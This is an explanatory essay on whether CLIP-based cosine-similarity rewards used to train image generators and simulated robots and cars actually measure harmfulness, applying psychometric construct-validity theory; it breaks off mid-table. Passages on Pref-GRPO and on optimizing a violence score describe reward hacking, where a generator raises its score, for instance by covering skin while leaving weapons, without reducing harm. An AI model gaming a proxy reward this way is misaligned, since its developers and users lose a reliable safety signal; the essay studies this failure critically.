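# Whether embedding-similarity rewards measure harmfulness

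## How a cosine similarity becomes a safety reward

An embedding-similarity reward is a score for training an AI system, computed by comparing an image with a written description. One neural network turns the image into a list of numbers, another turns the description into a list of the same length, and the reward is high when the two lists point in nearly the same direction. Engineers use such scores to train image generators, simulated robots and simulated cars because this saves work and money. To reward a robot for kneeling, they can write one sentence describing the pose instead of writing code that recognises kneeling or paying people to rate many attempts.

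The same arithmetic yields a safety reward when the sentence describes something harmful or something safe. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) trains an image generator this way to stop it from producing nudity. *VLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) trains a simulated car to avoid scenes that match the text "two cars have collided with each other on the road". Both use the match between a picture and a text as an indicator of harmfulness. Harmfulness is a construct, an attribute that people can't observe directly and have to infer from indicators. Whether the match is a good indicator is an empirical question, and it helps to know first how the match is calculated.

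### How CLIP learns to match pictures and captions

Most of these rewards use CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a model that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with the text that accompanied it. The name CLIP now also covers models that others have built in the same way.

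CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector of fixed length, called an embedding. In the version that most early work used, the vector has 512 numbers, none of which has an assigned meaning. Training shapes where the vectors lie relative to one another. Both encoders map to the same space, called the joint embedding space, so a picture can be compared with a sentence.

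Training runs in batches of N image-text pairs. The encoders produce N image vectors and N text vectors, and the program computes the similarity of every image with every text. That makes an N × N grid in which N entries belong to real pairs and the other N² − N to mismatches. Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of image i and text j, and τ for a scaling number called the temperature. The loss over images is then

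$$L_{\text{image}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption for image i, out of all the captions in the batch. A second loss does the same for picking the right image for each caption, and CLIP trains on the average of the two. This contrastive loss raises the similarity of real pairs and lowers the similarity of mismatched pairs. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each training step involved more than a billion similarities.

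CLIP is trained only to tell which text, taken whole, came with which image. Encoding a detail of an image therefore doesn't reduce the training loss unless it helps to pick the image's caption out of the batch. CLIP's developers first tried a network that predicted captions word by word, but dropped it because it learned too slowly. CLIP also learned its temperature τ during training, starting from 0.07, with 1/τ capped at 100. At that cap, a caption whose similarity to the image is 0.01 higher than another's gets about 2.7 times the probability. So CLIP can match images to captions well even when the similarities lie very close together.

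CLIP's training loss has no term for harm. If CLIP's vectors carry information about harmfulness, that information comes from differences between the captions of harmful scenes and other captions.

### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their lengths.

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

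For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the sum of products is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. Doubling u to (6, 8) doesn't change the result, because cosine similarity depends only on direction. It ranges from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction). Programs usually scale every embedding to length 1 first, so the cosine is just the sum of products.

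Image-text cosines usually fill only a small part of the range from −1 to 1. In *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) used the cosine to grade machine-written captions and saw values from roughly 0 to roughly 0.4, none of them negative. They multiplied the score by 2.5 to spread it over the interval from 0 to 1, which makes the numbers easier to read without changing any ranking. A cosine of 0.27 between a photograph and a sentence therefore doesn't indicate a poor match, and it isn't a percentage.

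### From a single goal text to a safety direction

The simplest reward is the cosine itself. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, called their method VLM-RM and set

$$R(s)=\cos\big(\text{image of state } s,\ \text{goal text}\big)$$

where the state is the situation of a simulated humanoid robot at one moment and the goal text is a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". A single human rater then watched 100 attempts per task and counted an attempt as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of the time. Kneeling, the lotus position, standing up, raising the arms and doing the splits all reached 100 percent. Hands on hips reached 64 percent, while standing on one leg and crossing the arms stayed at 0. The construct here was body pose, and the study has no bearing on harm except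 by analogy.

The analogy is still instructive because the reward depended on things other than the robot's pose. With the simulator's original colours and camera angle, the robot knelt successfully in 36 percent of attempts. More realistic textures raised that to 91 percent, and a better camera position raised it to 100 percent. The robot never learned to kneel when the reward came from any of three smaller CLIP models.

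The same team proposed a refinement, goal-baseline regularization. It adds a second text that describes the scene without the goal, for example "a humanoid robot". Let g, b and s be the length-1 embeddings of the goal text, the baseline text and the image, and let L be the line through b and g. The reward becomes

$$R(s)=1-\tfrac12\big\lVert \alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L\,s+(1-\alpha)\,s-g\big\rVert^2$$

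With α = 0 this is the plain cosine again, since for vectors of length 1 half the squared distance equals one minus the cosine. With α = 1 only the image's position along the line from baseline to goal counts, and everything at right angles to that line drops out. The hope is that this removes only irrelevant features, such as the background, the lighting and the presence of a robot. Rocamonde and colleagues said they could not be sure the line captures everything relevant, so they left α adjustable. They found that most intermediate values did better than either extreme. In the accompanying article *VLM-RM*, Lindner, Tan and colleagues (2023) added that they would not rely on the basic scheme alone to align powerful AI systems, and named its robustness under optimization as the first major open question.

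Other rewards at the time also measured along a difference between texts. *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes one that multiplies the change in the image since the start of an episode by the difference between an instruction and its reverse, such as opening and closing a microwave.

Driving made the single goal text awkward. "Drive safely" fits countless scenes and pictures none of them. An earlier driving method called LORD had turned the problem round and used only a text to avoid, with the reward 1 − cos(image, negative text). Huang and colleagues combined a text of each kind:

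$$R(s)=\alpha\cos(\text{image},\text{positive text})-\beta\cos(\text{image},\text{negative text}),\qquad \alpha+\beta=1$$

The paper sets both weights to 0.5. Its example of a positive text is "the road is clear with no car accidents", and its example of a negative text is the sentence about the two colliding cars. With equal weights, the formula simplifies to half the dot product of the image vector and the difference between the two text vectors. The car's reward therefore depends on where the image lies along one direction in the embedding space, from the collision sentence to the clear-road sentence. That direction also reflects any differences between the two sentences other than safety.

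The raw scores were tiny. Huang and colleagues clipped them to the range −0.03 to 0 and rescaled that range to run from 0 to 1. They multiplied the result by the maximum speed to get the car's target speed, so a change of 0.01 in the raw score within that range shifts the target by a third of the maximum. The choice of range suggests that most raw scores fell inside it. If so, CLIP matched ordinary driving images to the collision sentence at least as well as to the clear-road sentence. The full reward also multiplies in measures of how well the car keeps to its lane, how well it points along the road and how steadily it drives, so better driving after training is not direct evidence about the cosine part.

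*VLM-RL* includes a theorem stating that a policy trained to maximize this reward will achieve the desired driving behaviour and avoid the undesired kind. In the proof, states with a larger gap between their positive and negative similarities earn a higher reward, so an agent that maximizes reward comes to prefer them and moves over time toward the positive text and away from the negative one. This follows from the definition of the reward, but it is a result about similarities. To extend it to behaviour on the road, the theorem relies on its opening assumption that the embeddings "accurately capture the semantic content of observations and language goals". The theorem therefore can't show that the cosine tracks danger, because anyone who doubts that will also doubt the assumption. Huang and colleagues acknowledge a page later that the semantic reward alone could mislead training in complex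 driving scenes, which is why they added the vehicle data.

For image generators there is a further complication: the user's prompt. The usual reward for a generator is the cosine between the image and the prompt, and if the prompt asks for something harmful, that reward favours harmful images. Kumar and colleagues deal with this by moving the prompt's embedding before they compare it with the image. They start from anchor texts, written descriptions whose embeddings stand for a concept. Five describe safe images, among them "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", and three describe pornographic ones. (One of the five safe anchors reads, in full, "a safe", which as English names a strongbox.) The safety direction is the difference between the two average embeddings, scaled to length 1:

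$$v=\frac{\bar z_{\text{safe}}-\bar z_{\text{unsafe}}}{\lVert \bar z_{\text{safe}}-\bar z_{\text{unsafe}}\rVert}$$

For each prompt with embedding $z_T$, the method computes the product $z_T\cdot v$. A negative result classes the prompt as unsafe, and the reward for an image with embedding $z_I$ is then its cosine with a shifted prompt:

$$r=z_I\cdot z_T',\qquad z_T'=\frac{z_T+\alpha v}{\lVert z_T+\alpha v\rVert},\qquad \alpha=0.5$$

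Prompts that pass the test keep their own embedding, although the paper's pseudocode omits the test and shifts every prompt. The shift affects only the scoring, and the generator still receives the original words. The encoders come from HPSv2, a preference-scoring model made by fine-tuning CLIP on people's choices between images. The vectors used to define safety were therefore already adjusted to reflect which images people prefer.

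Multiplied out, the shifted reward is the image's cosine with the original prompt plus half its cosine with the safety direction, all divided by a number that is the same for every image made from one prompt. The reward therefore still includes the unsafe prompt at full weight. An image that shows the nudity the prompt asked for scores higher on the prompt term and, if the safety direction works as intended, lower on the safety term. Which term decides the ranking depends on how much each varies from image to image. Kumar and colleagues report rewards of about 0.25 to 0.30 for harmless prompts and below 0.08 for explicit images under the shifted reward. That suggests a strong safety term, although these figures compare different prompts, while training compares images made from the same prompt.

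### What a system does with the score

A diffusion model, the usual type of image generator, starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture remains. Different noise gives a different picture for the same prompt, and all uses of the reward rely on this.

The least invasive way to use the score is best-of-n selection, which generates n images, scores them, and keeps the one with the highest score. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) treats this as a random search over starting noises. The generator does not change. Only the order of the scores matters, so the same image is kept whether its score is 0.0001 or 0.1 above the next highest.

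Noise optimization searches more deliberately. *ReNO* (2024) takes one starting noise and improves it. As *Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP* (2025) writes out the objective, the method looks for the noise ε that maximizes

$$\sum_i \lambda_i R_i\big(G(\varepsilon,c),c\big)-L_{\text{reg}}(\varepsilon)$$

where G is the generator, c the prompt, each $R_i$ a reward with its weight $\lambda_i$, and $L_{\text{reg}}$ a penalty on the noise. Several of the rewards are CLIP similarities. The program calculates how the total would change with each number in the noise, moves the noise a little in the direction of improvement, and repeats this about 50 times. Generators that produce an image in one step suit the method best, as *CARINOX* (2025) explains, because the calculation then passes through the network only once per round.

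Some rewards do not allow that calculation, so a program can only try small random changes and keep those that score better. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (Kim, Kim and Ye, 2026) includes a small demonstration in which this search took 960 runs of the generator for a single sample, in 30 rounds of 32 trial changes. The paper's alternative is a small separate network trained to correct the starting noise in one step. On the demonstration's two conditions, the search reached rewards of 0.90 and 0.83, and the network reached 0.84 and 0.86.

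Reinforcement learning goes furthest, since it changes the model's own weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The robot and driving studies used established algorithms that take in the reward at every moment of an episode. For image generators, much recent work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training language models on mathematics and *Flow-GRPO* (2025) carried over to image generation. For each prompt the generator makes a group of images, and each image gets a score $r_i$. GRPO converts the scores into advantages:

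$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma+\delta}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's mean, σ is its standard deviation, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes the steps that led to that image more likely, a negative one makes them less likely, and a larger advantage in either direction produces a larger change. Each finished image gets one score, so every denoising step that produced it gets the same advantage, as *FlowErase-RL* (2026) describes. A clipping rule limits how much one update can change the model, and many versions add a penalty for drifting from the original model.

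Kumar and colleagues used groups of 16 images in their main experiments and groups of four in some others. They chose GRPO because scores for unsafe prompts differ in level and spread from scores for harmless ones, and without normalization the unsafe prompts would dominate training. That reason is sensible, but normalization also removes the level of the score, which might reflect how harmful an image is, before the score reaches the generator.

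### Four images from one prompt

Suppose a generator makes four images for one prompt, and they receive rewards of 0.262, 0.258, 0.271 and 0.265. These figures are invented, but their size is typical for such rewards. Their mean is 0.264 and their standard deviation is about 0.0047.

| Image | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.262 | −0.002 | −0.42 |
| 2 | 0.258 | −0.006 | −1.26 |
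| 3 | 0.271 | +0.007 | +1.48 |
| 4 | 0.265 | +0.001 | +0.21 |

The highest and lowest scores differ by only 0.013, yet training pushes the generator firmly toward image 3 and away from image 2. The update depends only on differences between the scores, so adding 0.1 to all of them, or subtracting it, leaves the last column unchanged. Image 3 gets +1.48 and becomes more likely even if all four images show the harm that the reward should suppress, and image 2 gets −1.26 even if all four are harmless. To work under GRPO, a safety reward therefore has to rank images from the same prompt correctly by harmfulness, often based on differences in the third decimal place.

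Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, compare a group of CLIP scores of 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390 with a group of 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369. The second group's spread is a tenth of the first's, but both groups produce the same advantages: −1.342, −0.447, +0.447 and +1.342. A real difference in quality and noise in the encoder can therefore change the generator by the same amount. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call the result an "illusory advantage". They show that the size of the update grows in proportion to 1/σ, so small differences count for more when the scores in a group are closer together. They blame this for reward hacking, in which the score rises while the images get worse. Their evidence concerns image quality, so it is an inference that a safety reward built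 on the same cosine would have the same problem, though the arithmetic is the same in both cases.

The strength of the effect depends partly on conventions. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the advantages vary with group size, score diversity and the formula for the standard deviation. The table's formula divides by the number of images. Dividing by one less, as statisticians do for samples, shrinks the four advantages to −0.37, −1.10, +1.28 and +0.18.

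One remedy is to subtract the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation, so that a group with a tenth of the spread gets advantages a tenth as large. Sun and colleagues found that this makes training sensitive to the overall scale of the reward, so they divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch and give extra weight to large advantages. Wang and colleagues instead use a separate model to compare the images two at a time, and reward each image with the share of comparisons it wins. They then subtract the group's mean and divide by its standard deviation as usual. With four images and a clear ranking, the win rates are always 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so the advantages are always the same four numbers, however trivial the differences between the images. The gain has to come from the comparison model judging close pairs better than the cosine does.

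## What it means for a score to measure harmfulness

Anyone who calls a cosine reward a safety reward treats it as a measure of a construct, like intelligence or anxiety in psychology. Psychologists say a score has construct validity if it reflects the attribute that people take it to measure. They disagree about what construct validity requires, and the differences matter for a score computed from pixels.

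### Validity as a pattern of evidence

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) begins with tests that can be judged against a criterion. An employer might test how well applicants handle blocks only to predict how well they will do the job. Job performance is the criterion, and the test is useful if its scores predict it. Construct validation becomes necessary when no available criterion fully captures the quality in question. Harmfulness is such a quality. Moderators' decisions, viewers' ratings and counts of complaints are all relevant to it, but none fully captures it.

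Cronbach and Meehl's main example is an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to justify using X to predict sweating, but not to show that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might measure academic ambition, and ambitious students would sweat too. Cronbach and Meehl therefore add more imaginary results, in which X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. The near-zero correlations matter as much as the high ones because they make it implausible that X measures ambition.

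A "nomological network", a set of laws that connect the construct to other constructs and to observations, ties such evidence together. A test gains support when its scores behave as the network predicts. For a cosine reward, someone would first have to write down predictions about harmfulness, for example that viewers report harmful images more often and that changing the lighting doesn't make an image more harmful. They would then have to check whether the cosine follows those predictions.

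People can agree that a test measures a construct only if they accept the same network of claims about it. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of two investigators, one who uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces one of them that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the other that it doesn't. This problem is severe for harmfulness. If a cosine similarity correlates strongly with nudity, someone who thinks all nudity is harmful will take that as evidence that it measures harmfulness, while someone who objects only to images made without consent will take it as evidence that it doesn't.

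Human judgement isn't automatically the standard either. In another of their examples, a psychiatrist rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter, which is no better a sample of rigidity than the test being validated. People first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with their sense of touch, and later trusted them over touch because the readings fitted other physical regularities better. A cosine score could in principle replace human ratings in the same way, but it would have to fit comparable regularities better than the ratings do, and disagreeing with the raters doesn't show that it does.

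Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, described every test as a "trait-method unit" whose scores vary partly with the trait and partly with the technique used to measure it. In early ratings of teachers, for example, intelligence and voice quality correlated 0.63, far more than the two traits plausibly do. Agreement between scores that comes from a shared technique is called method variance. To account for it, Campbell and Fiske asked for evidence of both convergent and discriminant validity. Convergent validity is agreement between a measure and independent measures of the same construct. Discriminant validity is a weak association with constructs the measure is not meant to capture, so a test can fail by correlating too highly with measures of those constructs.

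Campbell and Fiske put reliability and validity on one scale, which runs from agreement between very similar methods to agreement between very different ones. Two CLIP models that both learned from web captions are close to the reliability end. Comparing a cosine reward with another CLIP model's score is the easiest kind of check, but it therefore can't show that the reward measures harmfulness.

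### Interpretation or cause

*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) argues that validity is a property of how people interpret a test's scores and act on that interpretation, rather than of the test itself. Its principles apply to scores for objects as well as people, including the quality of artistic products, so they also cover image scores. On this view, whether a cosine similarity is valid depends on what it is taken to mean and how it is used. The same score might be good enough to sort images for a human moderator but useless as a training reward.

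Messick named two ways a score can go wrong, and both are easy to find in anchor texts. Construct underrepresentation means the score leaves out part of the construct. The unsafe texts in *SafeDiffusion-R1* all describe pornography, so its safety direction leaves out violence if it is used to measure safety in general. Construct-irrelevant variance means something outside the construct affects the score. One of the safe texts is "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", so an image might score higher because it looks like a photo.

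He also counted the consequences of using a score as evidence about it, but he separated faults in the measurement from faults in the policy. Designers of rewards could use this distinction. Suppose a reward against nudity makes a generator stop drawing beach volleyball. If this happens because the score treats swimwear as nudity, the measurement is at fault. If the generator stops drawing breastfeeding, the score may be accurate, and the fault, if there is one, is in the policy of penalizing nudity.

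Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, rejected most of this apparatus. They argued that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. In his doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, which contains an earlier version of the argument, Borsboom explains why a score can correlate with an attribute without measuring it. The loudness of thunder may correlate perfectly with the intensity of lightning, but a sound meter doesn't measure light. Similarly, a bathroom scale doesn't measure height, even though height and weight correlate at about 0.80.

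The causal account requires an attribute to affect the score, which is easier to show for a cosine than for a psychological test because an experimenter can edit an image and rescore it but can't raise a person's intelligence by a fixed amount. If adding a weapon to a picture and changing nothing else moves the violence score, the weapon caused the change. The account also requires the attribute to exist, and this is harder to show for harmfulness. "Contains a weapon" plainly names an attribute of a picture, but "harmful" may be only a common label for nudity, gore, humiliation and fraud, with no single attribute behind it that could affect the score.

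A reward also needs to measure its attribute well, which the account does not require. In the thesis, Borsboom separates how well a test measures an attribute from whether it measures it at all, and holds that bias and unreliability have no direct bearing on validity. A cosine that moved a little with nudity and a lot with lighting could therefore still count as valid, although a generator trained on it would learn mostly about lighting. For a training reward, it is better to treat causation as a necessary condition and also require the evidence that Campbell, Fiske and Messick asked for.

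### The same problem in computing

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied these ideas to computer systems. They distinguish a construct from its operationalization, the quantity used to represent it, and argue that computer scientists tend to conflate the two. One of their examples is software that selects American patients for extra care. Its makers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs and operationalized need as the cost of care. Black and white patients with similar needs had very different costs because they had different access to care, so the software could predict costs accurately and still select the wrong patients. Only 18 percent of the patients selected by one such model were Black.

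In Jacobs and Wallach's checklist, the tests already described come after a test of whether the operationalization covers the substance of the construct. When people disagree about the construct itself, as they do about fairness, Jacobs and Wallach ask whoever builds the measure to state which understanding it operationalizes, even if the disagreement remains unresolved.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, make defining the concept a separate step. They distinguish the background concept (the loose everyday idea), the systematized concept (an explicit definition), the instrument and the individual measurements. They observe that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. *Position* (2025) uses the same four levels and adds a process of interrogation, in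 which researchers question the results and may revise earlier steps. An embedding-similarity reward makes it unusually easy to skip the definition, since the instrument is a phrase. A designer can type "unsafe content" and have a working score a minute later without having decided what counts as unsafe.

Skipping the definition has caused problems elsewhere in AI evaluation. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, in *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*, argue that metrics built without a definition can mischaracterize unfairness because they overlook context. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that statistical estimates of language models' "capabilities" were often proxies for the models' size. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found that tests with the same safety label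 often rank models quite differently, so they may not measure the same construct.

### What harmfulness is a property of

A definition of harmfulness has to settle what the word applies to, and there are at least four candidates.

The image itself could be harmful. Some pictures, such as one of an open wound, distress viewers because of what they show. Even this depends on the audience, since a surgeon might learn from a picture that would horrify a child.

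The harm being scored could be the act shown in the image. A photograph of a beating records a harm to the victim that would have happened without the camera, and publishing the photograph may even help, as evidence or as news. A generated image usually depicts an act that never happened.

Harmfulness may also depend on how the image was made. A nude portrait that the sitter commissioned and one taken by a hidden camera may look alike. A generated sexual image with a real person's face can harm that person, while an equally explicit image of someone who doesn't exist does not cause that kind of harm.

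Finally, harmfulness can depend on how something is used. A blackmailer can use a photograph that its subject happily took for a partner. A picture of an ordinary house can become part of a threat when someone sends it to the owner with a note.

In simulated driving, a danger score for a camera frame has to measure what happens next, because the frame itself can't hurt anybody. The collision sentence in *VLM-RL* describes a harm that has already occurred, but a driver needs to recognize the danger in the seconds before it.

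### The ceiling on a score that uses only the image

If harm depends on consent, audience or purpose, two identical images can differ in harmfulness. An image-only score will be the same for both, however good the encoder is, so it can't reflect that difference.

Write x for the image, H for its harmfulness in context, and f(x) for any score computed from the image alone. The best guess at H from the image is the average harmfulness of all cases in which that image might occur, written E[H | x]. No image-only score can correlate with harm more strongly than this average does, so

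$$\operatorname{corr}\big(f(x),H\big)^2\le\frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(E[H\mid x]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(H)}$$

In a hypothetical set of 200 images, 100 are nude. Fifty of the nude images were shared without consent and are harmful (H = 1), and the other 150 images are harmless (H = 0). If the images contain no information about which nude ones were shared with consent, the best estimate of H from the image alone is 0.5 for a nude image and 0 for any other. The variance of these estimates is 0.0625 and the variance of H is 0.1875, a ratio of one third. A perfect nudity detector would therefore have a correlation of 0.58 with harm, the square root of that ratio, and no score based only on the image could correlate more strongly. Among the nude images, the detector would give no information about which were harmful.

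Jacobs and Wallach make a closely related argument about crime. COMPAS, a widely used American risk score, defined reoffending as a new arrest, but some crimes lead to no arrest and some arrests are mistaken. They conclude that no system can fully capture crime from arrest data. They add that COMPAS would probably agree with other scores based on arrests, and that this agreement would hide the problem. The same could happen with a panel of people who rate images without any context. The cosine lacks that context too, so it could agree perfectly with the panel even though neither would distinguish the commissioned portrait from the hidden-camera one.

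One reply is that the image or the prompt can contain evidence of context. A view through a half-closed door suggests a hidden camera, and a user's prompt may reveal what the picture is for. The more such evidence there is, the more the best guess varies from image to image, and the higher the ceiling rises. How far it rises is an empirical question, but this evidence can't reveal uses that nobody has thought of when the generator makes the picture.

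The better reply to the ceiling argument is to measure something narrower than harmfulness, such as whether an image depicts nudity or a person bleeding. These are attributes of the image, so the argument doesn't apply to them. Some cases are hard, such as marble statues and medical diagrams, but a written definition can settle them. Someone who trains a generator can't know what users will do with its images, so a rule about what it may depict could be the most that training can enforce.

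This reply is sound, but it changes what a successful result means. If training lowers a validated nudity score, the generator depicts less nudity. Showing that it also does less harm requires evidence about what people do with nude images and a judgement about the value of the harmless ones. Calling the nudity score a "safety" score hides that judgement, whereas Jacobs and Wallach argue for keeping such judgements in the open, where the people affected can dispute them, and not inside the mathematics.

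### The argument in seven premises

The claim that an embedding-similarity reward measures a stated construct, broad or narrow, well enough to train on depends on seven premises. In these premises, a higher score should indicate more of the harmful attribute.

1. The anchor texts express the construct.
2. The score rises with the degree to which an image shows what the anchor texts express.
3. The score agrees with independent measures of the construct.
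4. The score does not vary with other attributes, except as far as those really go together with the construct.
5. Where someone uses the score to predict harm, it does predict harm.
6. Equally harmful images get the same expected score whichever group the people shown belong to.
7. Premises 2 to 6 still hold for the images that a system produces once it is optimizing the score.

Premise 1 is about the wording of the anchor texts, so anyone can begin to check it by reading them. Separating it from premise 2 helps locate faults. If the anchor texts mention only pornography, a better encoder will not make the score cover violence. A clearer idea of wholesomeness will not help either if the encoder responds to the word "photo" and not to "wholesome". The causal account applies to premise 2, because the attribute has to change the score through its effect on the pixels.

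Premises 3 and 4 describe convergent and discriminant validity. The exception in premise 4 matters because some attributes, such as blood and violence, should correlate. A violence score unrelated to blood would be suspect. A harder test is whether the score distinguishes pictures that look alike but differ in harmfulness.

Premise 5 applies only to rewards that forecast something, such as a danger score for a simulated car, and so it doesn't apply to a nudity score. Messick held that validity doesn't require any one form of evidence as long as convergent and discriminant findings make a defensible case. On that view, a nudity score is no less valid for having no predictions to test.

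The property in premise 6 is called measurement invariance. A high overall correlation doesn't establish it. Suppose a nudity score ranked pictures of men correctly and pictures of women correctly, but added a constant to the score of every picture of a woman. It would correlate well with human ratings within each group and still penalize women's pictures for nudity they don't contain.

Cronbach and Meehl cite an earlier form of premise 7, a distinction by the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen: if coaching raises a pupil's test score and schoolwork also improves, the rise supports the test, but if only the score rises, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. Reinforcement learning on a reward is a very thorough form of coaching. Evidence for the other premises usually comes from images that nobody made to raise the score, so it doesn't carry over to images that a generator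 made for that purpose. Someone who trains a generator on the score therefore needs premise 7, unlike someone who only sorts existing images for human review.

### A worked multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske's procedure tests premises 3 and 4 together. It needs at least two attributes, each measured by at least two methods. Suppose CLIP and a panel of people each score 1,000 varied images for sexual content and for violence. The numbers below are invented.

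| | CLIP: sexual content | CLIP: violence | People: sexual content | People: violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP: sexual content | (0.95) | | | |
| CLIP: violence | 0.60 | (0.93) | | |
| People: sexual content | **0.70** | 0.35 | (0.90) | |
| People: violence | 0.15 | **0.45** | 0.20 | (0.85) |

The values in brackets are reliabilities, meaning the correlation of each measure with a repeat of itself that uses, for example, a reworded anchor text or a second panel. The bold values are the correlations between the two methods on the same attribute. Campbell and Fiske read such a table in four steps.

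The bold values should be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing, and both are. A researcher who stopped here could report that CLIP's violence score "correlates with human judgement at 0.45".

Each bold value should also exceed the correlations between different attributes measured by different methods, which are 0.35 and 0.15 here. Both do, although 0.45 is not much higher than 0.35.

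A measure should also correlate more with an independent measure of the same attribute than with a measure of another attribute that uses the same method. CLIP's scores for sexual content and violence correlate at 0.60 with each other. The sexual-content score passes this test because it correlates at 0.70 with people's ratings of sexual content, but the violence score fails because it correlates at only 0.45 with people's ratings of violence.

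The remaining step is to check whether the attributes show the same pattern of relations whichever methods one compares. With only two attributes, there is no pattern to compare, so a real study should include at least three.

The failure can't be put down to the images. If violent pictures in the set also tended to be sexual, the people's ratings would show it, and their two ratings correlate only 0.20. Most of the 0.60 must therefore come from something that the two CLIP scores share and the human ratings don't. The arithmetic of the cosine offers a source. Both scores are products of one image vector with a text vector. Write a and b for the two text vectors, all of length 1, and Σ for the covariance matrix of the image vectors. Then

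$$\operatorname{Cov}(z_I\cdot a,\;z_I\cdot b)=a^{\top}\Sigma\,b$$

If the two texts share a component, perhaps because both describe shocking photographs of people, that component enters both scores and tends to make them rise and fall together, regardless of how much sex or violence the images show. A generator trained to lower the violence score could do so by changing this shared component, for instance by covering bare skin, while leaving the weapons in the picture.

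Squaring correlations, as Cronbach and Meehl did, also puts bounds on how much of a score reflects its construct. If violence is defined to exclude sexual content, the 0.35 correlation between CLIP's violence score and people's ratings of sexual content suggests that at least 12 percent of the score's reliable variation is irrelevant. The 0.45 correlation suggests that at least 20 percent is relevant. The relevant share is therefore between 20 and 88 percent, assuming that people's ratings measure only what they are meant to, which they seldom do.

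Like CLIP, psychologists' measures often fail the comparison within a method. In data on schoolchildren that Campbell and Fiske reprinted, pupils' ratings of one another's courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74, while rated courtesy correlated only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test. Campbell and Fiske thought such failures were probably typical of research on individual differences. A score that fails may still carry some information about its attribute. But unlike an imperfect questionnaire, which doesn't alter the people who fill it in, a reward changes the generator, and the irrelevant part of the score affects that change along with the relevant part.

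The choice of images affects every number in such a table. Borsboom gives the example of a metre stick, which measures length even though its readings correlate with nothing in a set of rods of equal length. Group Relative Policy Optimization compares images from a single prompt, which may differ little in violence. If violence varies a quarter as much within such a group as across the 1,000 images, and everything else that moves the score varies as before, the correlation of 0.45 falls to about 0.12. The fall would be smaller if a shared prompt also held the irrelevant attributes steady, as it partly should. To measure the actual change, a researcher would have to compute the matrix within groups of images that share a prompt.

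## What cosine similarity between an image and a text captures

A designer who uses "a violent scene" as an anchor text assumes that the phrase expresses the construct they want to measure and that images showing more violence have higher cosines with it. Either assumption can fail even if the designer has a clear idea of violence. The size of a cosine may depend on incidental features of training, and CLIP may embed a phrase somewhere its everyday meaning would not suggest.

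### When cosines are arbitrary

The most general doubt about cosine similarity comes from work on recommender systems. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved that its value is arbitrary in some simple models. Their data form a table X with a row for each user and a column for each item, such as a film. The model learns two matrices, A and B, such that $XAB^\top$ comes close to X. Each row of XA is a user's embedding, each row of B is an item's embedding, and the dot product of the two predicts the user's interest in the item. One common training objective is to minimize

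$$\lVert X-XAB^\top\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert AB^\top\rVert^2$$

where λ sets the strength of a penalty on large values. A and B enter this expression only through their product. Now take any diagonal matrix D with no zeros on its diagonal, and replace A with AD and B with $BD^{-1}$. This multiplies each dimension of the user embeddings by some number and divides the same dimension of the item embeddings by that number. The product stays the same:

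$$(AD)(BD^{-1})^\top=ADD^{-1}B^\top=AB^\top$$

The predictions and the penalty are therefore unchanged, so the objective has the same value for every D. But the cosines change, as this invented example with one user and two items shows.

| User | Item 1 | Item 2 | Predictions | Cosine of items 1 and 2 | Cosine of user and item 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | 5 and −1 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
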